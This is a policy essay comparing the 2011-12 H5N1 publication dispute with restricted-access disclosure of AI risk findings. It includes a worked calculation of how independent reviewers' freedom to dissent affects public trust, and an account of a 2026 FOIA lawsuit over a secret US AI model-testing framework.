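H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams funded by the US government altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier, who led the team in Rotterdam, submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the team at the University of Wisconsin, submitted his to *Nature*.

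The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, read both manuscripts that autumn. It unanimously advised the journals to print the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government agreed, but the advice wasn't binding. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (20 December 2011), officials were also working on a way to give the details securely to "those with a legitimate need". That would have been a restricted tier much like the ones AI developers now propose.

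Officials had few ways to share the full H5N1 bird flu papers with only a selected group. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that US policy makes classification the only proper way to restrict the results of federally funded basic research. Classifying the papers would have shut out most of the foreign laboratories that track bird flu, and one of the two research teams worked in the Netherlands. American and Dutch export rules on sensitive information were another obstacle, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

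#### The meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They included both lead researchers, US officials, and representatives of the two journals and of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of each paper under tight security.

The participants then tried to work out how a restricted tier would operate. The WHO's report, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints, lists their questions: who would qualify, which organisation would decide, how it would send out the details securely, and whether the details would stay secret. They found no practical answer that anyone could put in place quickly. Laboratories in many countries needed to compare the mutations with samples from sick birds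 and people, and no existing body had the authority to approve them all.

Some participants also doubted that redaction would work. The teams had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could have worked out what was missing.

The WHO study group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for the two H5N1 papers because health authorities urgently needed the information. It preferred full publication after a delay, during which the WHO and others would explain the research to the public and review laboratory safety. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, did not support full publication. Everyone accepted that a system for sharing redacted details couldn't be set up quickly.

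Restricted access worked at the meeting, at least for two days. Twenty-two people of several nationalities read highly sensitive biology papers under supervision and debated them. But nobody could arrange the same access for scattered laboratories that needed to keep and use the data.

#### Why the board changed its mind

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It heard new unpublished data on the virus and was due to receive a classified security briefing. This time it unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

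NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers no longer seemed to offer a direct route to misuse, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. The majority also feared that other countries would see the US as hiding useful health information and cooperate less.

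The six dissenters had the same evidence but thought Fouchier's paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term, since his viruses still seemed as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. Twelve well-informed people with full access disagreed with six others on a basic question of fact, so one expert reader may not be enough for the pathogen finding.

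The government accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board still saw a need for secrecy in some cases, although it thought the revised papers were safer than the originals had seemed. Both sides still wanted a way to give sensitive details to selected readers. The board expected findings that needed such a system to appear "in the very near future" and urged the government to build it quickly. Progress on the wider system has been poor. In 2025 Atanda and colleagues wrote that slow and opaque reviews had made the board's more recent guidance on risky research difficult to apply.

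### How AI findings differ

A restricted tier should be easier to build for AI than for flu research. The developer owns the evaluation report, keeps it on its own computers and has no duty to publish it in a journal. It can require every reader to sign a contract before seeing the report, whereas the US government had no similar power over foreign flu laboratories. Fewer people are also in a position to fix the problem, because a handful of companies make the leading closed models, while the flu data had to reach surveillance laboratories around the world.

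In other ways, AI secrets are harder to keep. Repeating a ferret experiment requires a laboratory, but anyone with an account can try to get past a model's filter, so outsiders may rediscover the secret prompts at any time. In his *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), submitted to Congress, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that as AI makes software flaws easier to find, more people will find the same ones independently, and keeping them secret will be less useful. He concludes that the government should disclose flaws and help to fix them.

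His argument applies fairly well to the prompts in the pathogen file, since a developer can block them. It applies less well to the scores for each step, because an outsider would have to recruit people and run a trial to reproduce them. The scores should therefore have stricter and longer protection, even though the prompts may look more alarming.

AI also leaves less time to vet readers. If open-weight models catch up in biology as quickly as they have in hacking, a reader who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day of the finding might receive it after a comparable model was free to download. The biosecurity board had to improvise when two papers had already been submitted to journals. AI developers and governments can choose readers, sign the contracts and set up a secure room before there is a finding to disclose.

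## How the choice of readers affects belief in the public summary

Most people will never read the full version. They have to judge the pathogen finding from the public summary and from what they know about the people who did read the full version. Suppose the summary claims that a new filter blocks the dangerous biology questions. If only the developer's business partners have checked this claim, their approval means little, because they might well have approved it even if it were false. Approval means more if it comes from a biologist who has no stake in the product, has read the evidence, and could have objected publicly.

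### A worked example

Suppose readers review 1,000 claims, half of them true, so an outsider who knows nothing else gives each a 50% chance. True claims always pass review. When every reader shares the author's interests, false claims pass 80% of the time, perhaps because nobody wants to delay a release. The readers then approve 500 true claims and 400 false ones, so an outsider who hears that a claim has passed should raise her belief in it to 500/900, or about 56%.

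If an independent reader catches 70% of the 400 remaining false claims and is allowed to say so, she objects to 280 of them. The claims that pass without an objection are then 500 true ones and 120 false ones, so an outsider should raise their belief in any one of these claims to 500/620, or about 81%.

Suppose instead that the independent reader has signed an NDA that forbids public dissent. She finds the same 280 false claims, but the public still sees 900 approvals, so the figure stays at 56%. She may privately persuade the author to correct some of the claims, which would make the summaries more accurate, but outsiders couldn't tell how often she succeeded. In this example, admitting an independent reader gives the author no credibility unless that reader is free to disagree publicly.

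If *p* is the outsider's belief before the review and *f* is the share of false claims that pass, her belief after an approval is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table uses *p* = 50% throughout.

| Who reads the full version | False claims that pass | Belief after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who share the author's interests | 80% | 56% |
| Also an independent reader who may object | 24% | 81% |
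| Also an independent reader who may not object | 80% | 56% |
| Also an independent reader who, as far as outsiders know, is equally likely to be free or silenced | 52% | 66% |

The last row is probably the most common case, because outsiders often know who reviewed a document but not what the contract said. If a developer allows dissent but keeps its contract private, belief in its public summary is about 15 percentage points lower than if it published the contract.

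Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the independent reader wrongly objected to one true claim in ten, her silence would raise belief to 79% instead of 81%, and an objection would lower it to about 15% instead of zero. Her silence is evidence only if she has read the file. Members of Congress could have read the doubts in the 2002 Iraq estimate, but few did, so the public learned very little from their access.

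People don't necessarily reason like this. In 2014 the psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd published experiments in which people rated foreign-policy information, and decisions based on it, more highly when told the information was secret. People may react differently to AI test results, but an official who mentions classified evidence could well win more trust than the calculation supports. That trust may not last once a secret assessment turns out to be wrong.

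### Sceptics, scientists and foreign states

Domestic sceptics start from a lower figure. Someone who gives the filter claim a 20% chance of being true should raise that only to 24% when the author's friends approve it, but to 51% when a free and independent reader finds nothing wrong. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, is an example of this scepticism. It argues that the public shouldn't trust the administration blindly, because it has played companies off against one another and retaliated against some AI developers. Since officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, a sceptic also can't tell whether the centre's silence about an American model means it found nothing.

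However, some sceptics think developers hide dangers, while others think they exaggerate them to advertise a model or keep out competitors. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that secrecy leads people to suspect cronyism when the government approves a model, and raises similar questions when it blocks one. A reviewer known for warning about AI might reassure the first group that nobody has played down the pathogen finding, but would do little to persuade the second that it is serious. Two reviewers with different leanings would be more convincing than two who agree about most things.

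Scientists outside the restricted tier will mostly question the 70%. If a virologist thinks a general AI evaluator would catch only 20% of the remaining false claims about biology, approval raises her belief to just 61%. She needs to know the reviewer's field, which parts of the file the reviewer saw and how long the review took. She would also want to know whether the reviewers disagreed. Scientists learned much more from the US biosecurity board's published vote of 12 to 6 on one of the H5N1 papers than they would have from the word "approved".

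A foreign state may accept that the reviewer is competent but doubt that she is free to object. Her government could revoke her clearance, and her employer might depend on federal grants. If foreign officials think she would publicly object to only 10% of the remaining false claims, her approval raises their belief from 50% to 58%, barely more than approval from the author's friends could. Better credentials would do little to reduce this doubt. A reviewer whose career depends on another government would help more, as would a contract that visibly protects the reviewer's right to object.

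### The trusted-partner list and the lawsuit

Outsiders have a similar problem in the dispute over the US framework for testing new models, which is about rules and access to models rather than a risk disclosure. They must judge the government's decisions without knowing the criteria or who benefits.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department eased its order against Anthropic by letting about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, but it named them only in an unpublished annex. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the official purpose of choosing trusted partners, which includes promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. That purpose is too broad to serve as a criterion. A bank and a water company could both claim to qualify, and if only one were admitted, the other could not work out why.

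On 3 August, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials had finished the framework on time, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. An unnamed official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House discussed the framework the next day with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). So the only known readers outside the government were companies with a direct interest in the rules, much like the readers in the first row of the table above.

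Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, to ask four agencies on 7 August for the framework, the names of its participants and its legal authority. Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The other three agencies gave no substantive answer, and Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for access, and says that the group does not seek classified benchmarks or thresholds.

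Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) proposed that the agencies hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. The group wanted Congress to see GOLD EAGLE's terms before deciding whether to renew the clearinghouse's legal protections, which were due to expire that day.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint status report on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms companies had received, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

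On 30 October the cyber director's office refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a news site's account of the government's letter and index, describes 30 records totaling 60 pages.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
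| A draft executive order from 24 May, which the government offered as the record on legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, from 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information, and Exemption 3 protects material that another law, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, makes confidential. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. Officials said they could not separate out any part of a record for release. Bot Mutiny found no entry in the index for the GOLD EAGLE terms.

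The use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the August remark, which implied that the framework was unclassified. That month, The Next Web also reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The official may have spoken carelessly, or the final text may include a classified threshold. American rules also allow a senior official to classify a document after someone requests it. But if the draft companies reviewed contained the same classified passages, the employees who read it should have held clearances.

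Exemption 5 is also open to challenge. It generally protects the advice that leads to a decision, not the final policy an agency applies. The government might answer that the framework isn't final, since The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that the administration's defenders described it as still changing. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions.

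### What outsiders said secrecy cost them

Several people described the effects of this secrecy in sworn declarations for Protect Democracy. The fullest account is *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Rothrock, 2026). Rothrock founded Legion, the legal software company that had sued over the June order. He learned of the order when Fable 5 stopped working while he had four large projects in development. Legion had no access for 18 days and no way to apply for it.

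The order itself caused that loss, so publishing the criteria might not have prevented it. Rothrock's complaint about planning is more relevant. He must decide whether to take engineers off the product to build backups in case another model disappears, and the decision depends on what could trigger a suspension. Customers ask whether their software could stop overnight, and he can't tell them. He also doesn't know whether any competitors are among the 100 organisations. Rothrock doesn't oppose careful reviews, and he accepts that the hidden criteria may be fair.

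*Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Chavez, 2026) describes a similar problem for investors. Chavez runs a firm that founds and funds start-ups. He had built data companies under strict European and American privacy laws, and could plan for those laws because he could read them. Some of his companies existed only because a published rule had created a problem for customers. He argues that secret rules favour established companies, which learn them in private meetings, and that an investor who can't assess the rules may never found a new company. Chavez gives no figure for lost investment and has an interest in helping start-ups, but his comparison between strict public rules and secret ones is persuasive.

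Restricting the full version leaves journalists unable to check what officials tell them. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit publication Tech Policy Press, says his reporters can't compare official statements with the framework or report which companies are inside it. He wanted to investigate whether access had favoured government insiders or benefactors. He doesn't claim that it had, only that journalists can't find out. This also hurts an honest administration, because nobody can clear it of the suspicion.

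Becker made a similar objection on behalf of California's legislators. The complaint adds that independent evaluators can't tell whether the framework tests for the kind of failure that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. Although all of these people were helping one side of a lawsuit, the three declarations from outside government ask mainly for rules, criteria and names, and none asks for test questions.

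### The government's reasons

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Secrecy is clearly justified for the test questions and thresholds, which would lose much of their value once published.

The reasons for hiding the partners' names have some merit. According to Bot Mutiny, officials say they derived the list from confidential customer lists that developers submitted for national security purposes. Developers might stop supplying such lists if competitors could read them. Thieves could also use a public list to find organisations with logins for a model that finds security flaws. If the list covered most large banks or water companies, attackers could work out which ones lacked the model's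 help.

A more innocent explanation, from a columnist at Semafor, is that the government has little to hide yet because it is still working out how to test these models. The seven-page framework fits that view. Officials may not want to publish a rough draft that companies would treat as settled policy. But they could still state who may apply and who decides, even in a short, unfinished text.

Official approval is also weak evidence if outsiders can't examine it. Cato Institute's *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won’t Reassure Anyone* raises the case of a developer that makes a false safety claim and still gets the government's approval. In the worked example, this happens with 80% of false claims. Government reviewers may catch far more than the other 20%, but officials have published nothing that would let the public check.

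### Publishing the secrets or publishing the rules

Critics and defenders of secrecy often conflate the demand to publish the secrets, such as the test questions, thresholds or pathogen scores, with the demand to publish who may see them and how they qualified. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. He is right about the admission criteria, but publishing the partners' names requires more care.

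Public criteria for a restricted tier would let a suitable biologist apply without knowing anyone at the company. Outsiders could also notice when a reader doesn't meet the criteria, which would make it harder to admit only friends or to exclude a critic without giving a reason. In an emergency, officials could admit somebody at once and publish the reason later. The government already publishes its standards for granting security clearances, which protect far more dangerous secrets than a list of software customers. A spy could study those standards before applying, but investigators still check the answers.

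A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* also criticises the lack of criteria for trusted partners. It objects to the same officials setting the standards and checking models against them, and recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. The centres would add expertise, but their contracts would have to let them publish disagreements with the government.

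Whether to publish names depends on what those named have access to. Naming the organisations that can use Mythos 5 might help a thief, so the government could instead publish the number in each industry and let congressional investigators compare the full list with the criteria. The names of people who have only read a disclosure are less sensitive, particularly if the file stays on the developer's own system. For example, METR named itself when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. A scientist who fears harassment or foreign spies could ask the developer to name only her institution.

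Publishing the readers' names also makes their silence more informative. If the public knows that a biologist read the pathogen file and was free to endorse the summary, people will notice if she doesn't. They would miss her refusal if they didn't know she had read the file.

The public summary of the pathogen finding could include a short statement about who saw the restricted details, which would give an attacker almost no useful information. The statement might report that two biologists from named universities saw the trial's design and the scores for each step, but not the prompts that got past the filter. It would also state who chose and paid them, link to the criteria they met, quote the clause that lets them disagree in public, and record whether they did.
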